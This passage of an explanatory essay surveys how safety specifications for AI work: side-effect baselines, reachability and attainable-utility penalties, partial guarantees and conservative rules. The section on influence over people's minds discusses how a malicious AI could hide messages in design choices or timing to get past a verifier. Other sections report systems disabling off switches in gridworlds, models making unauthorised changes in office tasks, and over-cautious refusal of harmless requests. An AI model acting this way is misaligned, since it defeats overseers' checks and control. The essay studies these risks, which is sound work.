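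This flexibility is useful for describing a dispute. Suppose a hospital uses an AI that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what a doctor would probably have found. The hospital argues that using the AI is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. The definition makes it clear that they disagree about the default. Someone has to choose that default before the proof starts, and the proof will be equally valid with either choice.

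This brings back part of the question about values. In the golf and tipping examples, the facts and the preferences can be identical, but the verdict still depends on what one person may reasonably expect from another. So a rule against harm cannot be neutral about what people owe each other.

The rule is still easier to write than a complete account of human values. In many settings, people have already agreed on a default. Drug trials compare a medicine with a placebo or an existing treatment, courts compare a doctor's decision with accepted practice, and engineers compare the load on a power line with its rating. A specification can use these defaults, although the people it affects may still want to challenge them.

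A general-purpose assistant has no such default. Beckers and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, the default should be a function that gives a value for every context. If an assistant gives medical advice in one conversation and manages investments in the next, that function would have to cover much of what people expect from doctors, advisers and strangers. Writing it would require much of the specification work that a rule against harm was supposed to avoid.

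ARIA now treats this as a research problem. In its 2026 thesis, it accepts that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and trade-offs between competing preferences, and it seeks ways for the people affected to deliberate over these choices. Those people would also have to agree on what inaction means for an AI that makes thousands of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next.

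## Choosing the comparison when effects unfold over time

A controller that acts every few seconds needs a comparison at every step, and "if it had done nothing" can then mean several things. It could mean that nobody ever switched the system on, or that the system skipped only its latest action. ARIA's comparison with doing nothing fits both readings. Researchers have studied this choice as part of the problem of *side effects*, meaning changes to the world that a system's task did not require. They have mainly compared three baselines:

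- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the system began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the system had never acted.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the system had skipped only its latest action.

Most of this research concerns systems that learn by collecting numerical rewards. The designer discourages side effects by subtracting a penalty:

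total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

Here d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and β sets how much that matters. A safety specification could put an upper limit on d.

### The starting state and interference

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) defines two rules for planning programs that compare later states with the starting state. The rule dont-disturb(C) requires that wherever condition C holds at the start, it still holds after every action. The rule restore(C) requires only that C hold again when the plan is finished, and the user's goal takes priority if the two conflict. Suppose a user asks a program to bring disk use below 90%, and a dont-disturb rule protects files that have no backup. The program must back up the files before deleting them, find another way to free space, or refuse.

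Weld and Etzioni assumed that only the program changes the world. Without that assumption, the dont-disturb rule, taken literally, would require the program to stop people from deleting their own files. Weld and Etzioni considered making the program responsible for other people's actions too, but warned that it might tidy up while someone was still working, which they guessed users would find "extremely annoying".

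Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call this problem *interference*. In one of their simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while a robot walks to a goal nearby. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot that loses reward for irreversible departures from the starting state takes the sushi off the belt. The starting state works well as the comparison only where little changes by itself, such as a room in which the robot must walk around a vase.

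### The inaction baseline and offsetting

The inaction baseline removes the robot's reason to take the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But it can reward a robot for undoing its own work, a behavior called *offsetting*.

In another simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot earns 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The simulation lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase would break at step 5 without the robot, and the robot loses 1 point for every step at which the vase's condition differs from this baseline. If the robot keeps the vase safe, it loses 16 points (steps 5 to 20) and finishes with 34. It scores higher if it collects its 50 points and then puts the vase back on the belt. If the vase then breaks at step 8, the robot loses only 3 points and finishes with 47.

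### The stepwise baseline and delayed effects

In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent offsetting. With this baseline, the robot is penalized once for lifting the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing keeps the vase safe, so putting it back would be a new change and would be penalized again. The robot has no reason to take the sushi either. Later work such as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline for the same reasons.

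However, a simple version of the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When the vase does break, it would have broken even if the robot had skipped its latest action, so the robot never receives a penalty. The usual fix is to compare two simulated futures, one in which the robot takes the action and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. The vase breaks only in the first, so the robot receives the penalty when it puts the vase on the belt.

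*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where this repair fails. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the simulated robot never closes it. Once the real robot is outside, the vase will break by default, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door. If the penalty counts improvements as well as losses, closing the door increases the penalty. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world where the door never opens and the vase survives, so the robot has a reason to close the door behind it.

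Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory. The robot should close the door, because that undoes a by-product of getting to the shop, but it should not put the vase back on the belt, because that undoes the purpose of the task. The inaction baseline encourages both actions, while the stepwise baseline encourages neither. They suggest using a causal model to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, so that the robot leaves those alone and can undo everything else. They offer no equivalent method for continuing tasks that have no single goal state, such as balancing a power grid.

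A specification that limits each step separately can also allow large cumulative losses, because each comparison starts from the latest state and earlier losses no longer count. Suppose each action may leave things at most 0.1% worse than doing nothing at that step would. After 1,000 actions, the system could have destroyed 63% of what people value without breaking the rule, since 0.999^1000 is about 0.37.

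### Two ways to measure the difference

Designers also have to choose the measure d. If d only records whether the system can return to the baseline state, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder it has become to reach every possible state:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over every state x in S.

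Here s is the current state, b is the baseline state, and S is the set of all states. R(s; x) is 0 if the system cannot get from s to x. If it can get there in n steps, R(s; x) is γⁿ, where γ is 1 or slightly less.

Suppose the robot could reach all 100 states from the baseline, and γ is 1. Pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, leaves 20 states within reach, so d is 0.8. Pushing the box to one side leaves 90, so d is 0.1. The lower d gives the robot a reason to push the box aside even if that route is longer.

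*Attainable utility preservation*, the method that Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how an action changes the system's ability to achieve a set of other goals:

penalty = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), with both sums over the goals i.

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the system could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s. ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose there are two goals, worth 10 and 4 if the system does nothing, and 7 and 6 if it acts. The values change by 3 and 2, a total of 5, and the do-nothing values add up to 14, so with λ = 0.67 the penalty is 0.67 × 5/14 ≈ 0.24.

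The goals can be random because an action that spoils many unrelated goals will probably also spoil the ones people care about but never wrote down. In one of the 2019 tests, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. The formula penalizes gains as well as losses so that it also discourages a system from disabling its off switch, which would make the system better able to achieve almost any goal.

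### What the experiments found

Turner and colleagues compared the baselines in five *gridworlds*, which are small simulated rooms divided into squares. The systems in the table all used attainable utility preservation and differed only in their baseline.

| Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes a box into a corner | No | No | No |
| Bumps into a person | No | No | No |
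| Disables its off switch | Yes | No | No |
| Puts a rescued vase back on the belt | No | Yes | No |
| Stops a pallet from reaching a person | Yes | No | No |

The experiments in the first paper by Krakovna and colleagues show that a penalty with the wrong baseline can be worse than no penalty. Scores range from 0 (the unwanted behaviour) to 1 (the best possible) and are averages over 20 runs. Without a penalty, the robot scored 0.8 in the sushi restaurant and 0.98 with the vase. Relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline reduced the sushi score to 0. With the inaction baseline and γ slightly below 1, it reduced the vase score to 0. With γ equal to 1, the robot left the vase alone after rescuing it, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so was not penalised.

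Their 2020 method rewards a robot for keeping possible future tasks within reach. Without a baseline, the robot took the sushi in every episode, because some future task might need it. With the inaction baseline, the reward excluded tasks that would have become impossible anyway, and the robot never took the sushi. Larger problems need a neural-network approximation, which was less reliable. In the largest test, the robot using it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for a robot without the reward.

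Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die on their own. In a task where new cells kept appearing at random, their system earned 111% of an ordinary system's reward and caused 39% as many side effects, while a system with a simple penalty for differing from the starting state usually earned no reward. In a task without such random growth, attainable utility preservation prevented only a quarter of the side effects, and the simple penalty prevented more. The better baseline therefore depended on how much the world changed without the system.

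In all these tests, the researchers decided beforehand which behaviour was right. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge there may be bad incentives they did not consider.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

These methods work best when the system has a harmless way of doing nothing. A cleaning robot can stop where it is, but a car in traffic needs someone or something to steer it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road would crash if it stopped acting at any moment, so the stepwise baseline always includes a crash. The car then receives no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, since the crash would have spilled it too. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the system takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

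For a grid controller, "doing nothing" could mean handing the grid back to human operators or leaving it unattended. Leaving it unattended is also ambiguous, since the controller could hold every power station at its current output, or send no signals and leave each station to its own controls.

The baselines can also give different results for a service that people already rely on. Suppose a clinic's staff used to book 300 patients a day, and the AI that replaced them books 500. If the AI stops, nobody gets an appointment. The stepwise baseline records no harm, because stopping is the same as doing nothing. The inaction baseline records the loss of 300 appointments a day, because the staff would still be booking patients if the AI had never replaced them. If the AI instead cuts its bookings from 500 to 300, the inaction baseline records no harm, even though 200 patients a day lose their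 places.

One remedy is to compare the system with a policy that experts know to be safe, much like the fallback controllers engineers already use. For the car, this could mean following the road. Lindner and colleagues warn that such policies take time to design and are not always feasible.

### Fixing the default in a contract

Anyone who wants a system to look safe has a reason to compare it with something worse. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes that a contract should fix the comparison before the system starts work. For each action with outside consequences, the contract names a milder substitute that serves the same intent. Instead of sending an email, the system would save a draft; instead of paying an invoice, it would prepare the payment for approval. Each action then has a price, or toll:

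toll = ρ(loss if the system takes the action) − ρ(loss if it takes the substitute).

Here ρ measures risk and can give extra weight to severe losses. Suppose ρ is $400 for a large refund, $50 for a draft refund that a person must approve, and $390 for a refund through an unreliable old program. The toll of the large refund is $350 compared with the draft, but only $10 compared with the old program. An operator who could choose the comparison afterwards would choose the old program, but the contract prevents the operator from choosing it then.

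The system starts with a fixed budget. It may take an action only if a cautious estimate of the action's toll fits within the remaining budget, and that estimate is then subtracted. Otherwise the software blocks the action, uses the substitute or asks a person. If the estimates are high enough, the total toll cannot exceed the original budget. This helps with gradual losses because the budget does not reset at each step.

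*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a working version that sorts actions into seven classes, four of which have milder substitutes. For the other three (reading data, adding records and making payments below a cap), the "substitute" is the action itself, so the toll is zero. The contract must publish the cap and keep it fixed, but whoever sets the cap also decides which payments have a toll of zero. In a live test, three AI models proposed changes to a real database, and the software prevented any loss when the budget was low.

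The test shows that such a contract can work in practice, but not that it substitutes the right actions. If the email is an urgent warning about a gas leak, saving it as a draft could be far more dangerous than sending it. An operator and an insurer might also agree on a default that suits them both but not the people the system affects.

### Technical questions and value judgements

Some questions about baselines have technical answers. To test whether a penalty encourages interference, Krakovna and colleagues remove the task reward and check whether following the baseline still earns the best score. If it does not, the system has a reason to interfere. They proved that their 2020 method passes this test in any world without randomness.

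Handling chaotic systems is also largely a technical problem. A robot that crosses a street might change the weather weeks later, so comparing exact outcomes could penalise it for almost any movement. Lindner and colleagues favour comparing probabilities instead. If a storm is equally likely whether or not the robot moves, the robot should receive no penalty. In 2021, they knew of no method that did this.

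But no calculation based only on the robot's surroundings can show whether it should put the vase back. In Turner and colleagues' version of the story, someone threw the vase out by mistake and the robot's job was to rescue it. If the owner had meant to throw it out, and the robot had lifted it only to clean the belt, putting it back would be right. The belt, the vase and the robot's movements could be the same in both cases.

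Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something about how the world came to suit people. The starting state assumes that people have already arranged things as they want, the inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way serve people's purposes, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep adjusting to what the system does. Even if everyone at the clinic agreed on these facts, they could still disagree about whether patients are now entitled to 500 appointments a day or only the original 300.

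The measure of difference involves value judgements too. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the weight of its waste. It may choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Such a penalty can also discourage good side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that there is no need to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

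*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* compares how good outcomes are rather than how different they are. Under its definition, a system's performance is detrimental if the designer values the result less than the world without the system. A robot judged this way would have no reason to break the vase it had saved. But the comparison requires knowing how much the designer values each outcome, and designers turned to side-effect penalties because they could not write all of those values down.

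An evaluation can also check whether the user authorised the AI's changes, which requires no baseline. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 8.4% on average in a group of tasks with unambiguous requests. The researchers didn't have to work out what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, but they had to state which changes the user had allowed in each task.

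## Hazards that a partial specification leaves out

Designers who can't write down everything people value can still name some outcomes that nobody wants. A *partial specification* rules out only those outcomes. For an AI system that designs machinery, it might forbid the system to copy itself to other computers, change its own source code or send messages outside an approved channel. People can check these rules without defining what makes a life go well.

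### The case for a short list

In forum posts collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, David Dalrymple (davidad), first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes the aim as a formal property that would limit some of the worst outcomes and secure a minimum of good ones, such as access to resources for everyone. He does not try to work out what humanity would want if it were wiser. He wants several people to review and approve the property, and automated tools to search it for holes.

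Many narrow guarantees could also combine to give broader protection, according to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A proof about one water system protects only that system, but engineers could use the same workflow for power grids, transport and computer hardware, which would leave a criminal or a rogue AI with fewer easy targets. The post adds that people who don't trust each other can check a proof for themselves. Two governments that disagree about most of AI policy might still accept a proof that a computing cluster had stayed below an agreed amount of computation.

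A partial guarantee can still be worth having. Suppose an AI that runs warehouse robots could cause collisions, start fires or block the emergency exits. A proof that rules out collisions removes that part of the risk, even if nobody has started work on the other hazards. The gain is smaller if the system avoids collisions by parking its robots in front of the exits, because this increases a risk the proof doesn't cover.

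### How harm gets past the list

A proof that a system never takes any of the actions its specification forbids rules out a disaster only if every route to the disaster includes one of those actions. For example, an AI could leak a company's designs by copying the files to an outside computer or by persuading an employee to email them. A proof that the AI never opens an unapproved connection rules out the copying but not the persuasion, so the designs could still leak even though the proof is correct.

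Something similar happened to WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks in 2017, when Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens revealed a serious weakness in it. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, the phone and the router exchange a few messages, called the handshake, to agree on a secret key, which they then use to encrypt their data.

Researchers had proved security properties of both stages. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues showed in 2005 that the handshake produces a strong, secret key even if an attacker tampers with or replays the messages. Other proofs showed that the encryption is highly secure if the key is secret and the device never repeats a *nonce*, a number it combines with the key to encrypt each piece of data.

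The data were safe only if nonces also did not repeat. A device counts upwards to get a new nonce each time, but it restarts the count when it installs a key, so installing the same key again makes it reuse old nonces. The proofs did not establish that a device would install each key only once, and Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make devices reinstall one. The attacker could then read data, but the 2005 results remained true because the key was still secret and the attacker still could not forge handshake messages.

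The flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard, so devices that followed the standard correctly were likely to be vulnerable. The list of proved properties lacked "install each key only once" (a specification gap), and the formal model of the handshake had no step in which a device installed a key (a model gap). Adding the missing property would have required enlarging the model first.

Vanhoef found the problem while finishing another paper, when he reread some code that installs a key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, a post by Galois, a company that does verification work, replies that the proofs left this behaviour out intentionally, because each proof covers one part of the system's security. On this view, researchers could have used the proofs to see which parts still needed attention. That is reasonable advice, though twelve years passed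 before anyone found the weakness.

The difficulty had been thinking of the property to prove, since formal methods handled the hazard once people knew about it. Researchers later built a model of WPA2 that included key installation. The model exhibited the attacks when it had no countermeasures, and the researchers proved that certain countermeasures were enough to keep the keys secret.

### Accidents in which every part works

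The software safety specialist Nancy Leveson argues that many accidents happen even though every component meets its requirements. One of her examples in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The landing legs most likely produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew the legs could do this, and it was not a fault. The software probably treated the signal as a touchdown, as its requirements directed, and shut down the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres above the ground.

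The legs and the software both met their specifications, so proving that each one did would not have saved the spacecraft. Verifying the whole lander could have saved it, if the specification had been "keep the engines running until the lander is on the ground" and the world model had included the false signal.

Leveson therefore recommends starting with the losses people want to avoid and working back to the commands that could cause them. For each command, analysts ask whether harm could follow if the system fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. For "shut down the engines", asking about timing leads analysts directly to the accident scenario. These questions make hazards harder to overlook, but analysts still have to know that the legs can send a false signal.

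The car industry's standard for hazards of this kind is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers harm from driving systems that have no fault but are not good enough for the situation, such as a working camera that cannot make out a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers who follow it sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. They reduce known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it may operate. They look for unknown hazards through varied simulations, track tests and road driving, and by monitoring the cars after sale.

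Manufacturers that follow ISO 21448 must show that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but do not have to prove that no unknown hazard remains. A partial specification can help with known hazards. When testing reveals a new one, engineers can add a rule against it and try to prove that the system obeys the rule, but the proof does not help them find the hazard.

### Estimating what is missing

People can sometimes estimate how much is missing from a list without knowing what it is. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed, uses the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once:

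Pr(next event is of a new kind) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of events).

Suppose a company has recorded 200 incidents with its delivery robots and sorted them by cause. Some causes appear dozens of times, and 12 appear only once. The estimated chance that the next incident will have a new cause is 12/200, or 6%.

This works because 12 of the 200 recorded incidents, or 6%, have a cause that appears in none of the other 199. The next incident will have 200 others to match instead of 199, which makes little difference, so the chance that its cause is new should also be about 6%.

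In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argued that if the real world contains a very large number of rare surprises, developers may never make these vehicles acceptably safe by driving them and fixing each failure as it occurs.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the number of kinds of surprise matters. A company tests self-driving cars in two cities, and in each city a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 1,000 miles on average. One city has 10 kinds of surprise and the other has 10,000, all equally common within each city. The company drives 100,000 miles in each, meets about 100 surprises, and permanently fixes how its cars handle every kind they meet.

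| | City with 10 kinds | City with 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once every | 10,000 miles | 10 million miles |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 99 |
| Good–Turing estimate | About 0% | About 99% |
| Surprises after the fixes | About one in 22 million miles | Still about one in 1,000 miles |

The same effort nearly eliminates the danger in one city but removes only 1% of it in the other. The company can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which city it is in before it trusts a list of known hazards.

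However, the estimate has serious weaknesses for AI safety. It measures how often new kinds of event will occur, but not how bad they will be. Suppose one cause accounts for 1 in 1,000 robot incidents and kills 50 people each time, while the other incidents kill one person per thousand incidents. The deadly cause has an 82% chance of not appearing in the first 200 incidents. If it doesn't appear, it adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the share of incidents with unseen causes, yet it accounts for 98% of expected deaths.

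The calculation also assumes that future incidents will come from the same mix as past ones. That may not hold if the company moves to a new city or updates its software. An attacker breaks the assumption deliberately by looking for unrecorded weaknesses, and an AI that searches for high-scoring plans can break it without ill will. Records of ordinary Wi-Fi faults would have been a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do to WPA2.

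The estimate also depends on how people sort the incidents. If the company files every unusual event under "other", few causes will appear only once, and the estimate will be reassuringly low.

### Influence on people's minds

Some hazards are hard to specify even when everyone knows about them. One example is an AI that changes people's minds. When Dalrymple and colleagues announced their paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a commenter asked for a specification that would let a person radically change their ideas without letting an AI drive them insane. The commenter was probably Joe Collman, who wrote the objections that followed.

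A conversation may leave someone with new political views, a different career plan and less trust in old friends. Either good arguments or manipulation could cause these changes, and a list of forbidden words or topics would not distinguish the two. The commenter thought that researchers could probably formalise rules about respecting people's boundaries, but that these would not separate welcome influences from unwelcome ones. A specification that did so might be about as hard to write as a full account of human values.

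davidad largely accepted this for chatbots. He replied that until researchers solve the problem of aligning AI with human values, very capable systems should not influence people's minds at all, except through the effects of achieving goals that people have agreed in advance. (He meant systems at or above ASL-4, a danger level on Anthropic's scale.) He argued that AI could transform the economy without talking freely to the public. For example, robots could install solar panels while speaking to people only from a tightly structured script.

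He also said this could fail if a malicious system hid messages to people in unimportant details of an engineering design that still provably met its safety specification. He expected that training the system to avoid needless complexity would reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and wanted to fund an experiment on this.

Collman summarised the reply as an assurance that "the malicious superintelligence can only manipulate your mind indirectly", which he said was too weak for something called "guaranteed safe". He asked what would rule out ways of causing harm other than hidden messages. A system can also manipulate people by leaving information out, which a penalty on complexity might not prevent. More generally, he doubted that a system could help people in ways they had not considered and yet be unable to harm them.

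*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a stricter defence against hidden messages. The verifier could require a proof that a solution is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that solution or decline, so each use could convey at most one bit of information. If requiring a unique solution is too strict, people could limit the number of acceptable solutions. A free choice among 1,024 designs can carry 10 bits, and 1,000 such choices can carry 10,000 bits, enough for about 1,250 characters of ordinary text. A commenter on the post points out that an AI might also send information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses.

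These proposals replace the question of which influences are good with the question of how much the system can communicate, which engineers can measure much more easily. This is a strong reply for an AI that designs turbine blades, but it does not help with an AI tutor, doctor or adviser, whose purpose is to change what people believe and do. People already use chatbots in all these roles.

In another comment under the same post, someone who appears to be Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticizes this pattern, in which advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, and the dangers of current and near-future AI to argue that they are necessary. The criticism is fair when someone presents a proof about a power grid as progress on manipulation. It is less fair to the post, which says that the approach does not suit chatbots.

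### Two arguments that no list can be complete

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a more general objection from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, who wrote that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He argued that a proof would need a perfect measure of *epistemic uncertainty*, which is uncertainty due to lack of knowledge rather than chance.

Dalrymple concedes part of this in *A list of core AI safety problems*. He writes that people will not know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence will cause a catastrophe, and he proposes proving a limit on the probability instead. But that limit also holds only within a world model, so it does not close the gap between the model and the world. Dietterich is therefore right that nobody can prove from the model alone that the real-world risk is low. Krentsel and colleagues reach a similar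 conclusion about open and changing environments, because adding detail to a model does not show that it includes everything important.

Safety doesn't require perfection, though. An upper limit on the probability of events that the model leaves out would be enough, and engineers can sometimes support such a limit with evidence from testing and use. That evidence is strong for a lift but weak for a new kind of AI, for the same reasons that weaken the Good–Turing estimate.

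The objection also has less force against rules about what a system does. A proof that a controller never sends a command above a set voltage needs no model of the weather or human behaviour. It holds wherever the controller's hardware and software work as described. However, a controller that keeps every command within limits can still cut off power to a hospital. In an open world, people can prove much more about a system's outputs than about their effects.

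Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, claims that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as harm must be incomplete. The claim uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If half of all cases are harmful, then finding out whether a case is harmful provides one bit of information. Writing O for the truth about harm and I for the specification, Young states that

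I(O; I) < H(O).

The left side is the information the specification gives about harm, and the right side is all the information needed. Young says the inequality follows directly from the "data processing inequality", a standard theorem, and from the fact that harm is external to the AI. But the theorem shows only that the left side is no greater than the right. If a specification gives the correct verdict in every case, the two sides are equal. The strict inequality therefore depends on assuming that a specification always leaves out something relevant to harm. That assumption is plausible for harm in general, but it is close to the conclusion Young wants to reach.

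Even if the claim is true, an incomplete specification can be safe. Suppose an AI in a hospital receives 100 requests, of which 45 are clearly harmful and 45 clearly harmless. The other 10 depend on whether the patient has consented, which the specification does not record, and 5 of them are harmful. A specification that forbids all 10 prevents every harmful action, but the AI also refuses 5 harmless requests. One that permits all 10 allows 5 harmful actions. Both provide the same amount of information about harm, roughly 0.76 of the one bit needed. Young proposes this proportion as a measure of how well an AI is aligned, but it does not distinguish an overly cautious specification from a dangerously permissive one.

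Young's own remedy is to add limits on a machine's speed, force and reach. The machine's hardware would enforce them whatever its software did, as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high. These limits are a partial specification. A robot arm too weak to break a bone is safer, but it could still hand a patient the wrong medicine.

### Where the guarantee stops

A partial guarantee is most useful when people know exactly what it covers. Galois compares the search for flaws to pressing bubbles out from under an adhesive sheet you can't see. Someone who smooths one corner methodically can tell the next person to ignore it, but would have much less to pass on after prodding the sheet at random. A proof likewise shows testers which parts of the software are covered, so they can spend their time on the rest.

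This works only if the description is accurate. Galois admits that researchers are tempted to announce they have "proved this protocol secure" because the exact result sounds dull. A reader who thinks the proof covers even slightly more than it does may stop looking where a flaw remains.

False confidence can also cancel the benefit of a proof by encouraging wider use. Suppose a system causes ten serious incidents a year, eight from hazards listed in its specification and two from unlisted ones. A proof that rules out the listed hazards leaves two incidents a year. If the proof reassures the company enough to use the system five times as much, it will have ten again, all from unlisted hazards. Attackers can reduce the benefit too, because those who find a listed route closed may try an unlisted one.

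Hatfield-Dodds, if he wrote the comment, calls monitoring a system in use an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He would be right if the guarantee about the real world were complete, but with a partial one, operators still need the monitor to catch hazards that the specification leaves out. The danger is that someone reads the word "guaranteed" and switches the monitor off.

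## What conservative specifications cost in usefulness

Hazards are difficult to describe exactly, but advocates of guaranteed safe AI reply that a specification only has to forbid everything unsafe, even if it also forbids much safe behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues call such specifications "conservative" and describe them as sufficient but not necessary for safety. One of their examples requires that an AI have no incentive to influence the outside world or to find out anything about it.

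A conservative specification can be much easier to write than an exact one, but it can be too strict about one hazard and still leave out another. A pharmacist may not know the highest safe dose of a drug for each patient, but may know that half a tablet is below the toxic dose for every adult. The rule "never more than half a tablet" then prevents overdoses, but patients who need two tablets will go untreated. It also does not protect patients who are allergic to the drug.

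### Why false alarms are the price

The loss of usefulness is easiest to see in a reach-avoid problem. Let G be the set of goal states and F the set of forbidden ones. A plan solves the problem if, in every course of events the world model allows, the system eventually enters G and stays out of F until then. For a delivery robot, G might be the states in which the robot is at the customer's doorstep, and F those in which it is less than 0.3 metres from a person.

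A verifier can seldom calculate exactly where a plan could lead, so it works with a larger set of states that is easier to describe. Write Real(p) for the states that plan p could really lead to, and Model(p) for the states that the world model allows. The model is a sound over-approximation if

Real(p) ⊆ Model(p), for every plan p.

The verifier approves a plan p only if Model(p) contains no forbidden state, in which case Real(p) cannot contain one either. But if Model(p) contains a forbidden state that Real(p) lacks, the verifier raises a false alarm and rejects a safe plan.

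Suppose a robot would actually pass a pedestrian at a distance of 0.4 to 0.6 metres, but the model's predicted range is 0.1 to 0.9 metres. The verifier rejects the plan because 0.1 is below the limit of 0.3. It would accept the plan with a better model, whose range is 0.35 to 0.65. It would also accept the plan with a range of 0.45 to 0.55, but that model is unsound because it excludes distances that could occur. Where there is less room, the same error could lead the verifier to accept a plan that ends in a collision.

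A cautious rule causes false alarms even when the verifier's model is perfect. If people mind only when a robot comes within 0.3 metres, but the rule's author sets the limit at 0.5 to be safe, the verifier will reject a plan in which the robot comes no closer than 0.4 metres.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes showing that a virus cannot infect people by checking every protein it makes against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair would let the virus into a cell, there is no need to simulate a whole human body. But the test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies, which work by getting into cells. The post suggests developing antibodies against each suspect protein and refusing to make a sequence only if no antibody is possible. That would allow some of these therapies, though the post says the plan is too hard for current technology.

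### A safe distance between cars

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving developed at the company Mobileye. RSS requires that a self-driving car never cause an accident, provided that other drivers behave within reasonable limits. The researchers reject the most obvious specification, that the car must never be in an accident, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from hitting it. It could meet that rule only by staying parked. For one car following another, a short formula gives the distance in metres that caution requires.

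One of its rules is not to hit the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard, while the rear car speeds up for a moment before it responds and then brakes only gently. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. Its greatest acceleration during that time is a, and the weakest braking it will then apply is b. B is the hardest braking of the front car. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third its braking distance, and the last the front car's braking distance.

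Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other, when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, so it covers 15.4 metres and reaches 31.5 m/s before it brakes. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 124 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres, so the initial gap must be about 83 metres to avoid a collision. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s², it needs only 82.7 metres after responding, and the required gap falls to about 42 metres.

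The table adds two more cautious assumptions. The last column shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly this gap.

| Rear car's weakest braking | Front car's hardest braking | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 42 m | 2,300 |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m | 1,200 |
| 4 m/s² | Unlimited | 139 m | 750 |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 8 m/s² | 455 m | 230 |

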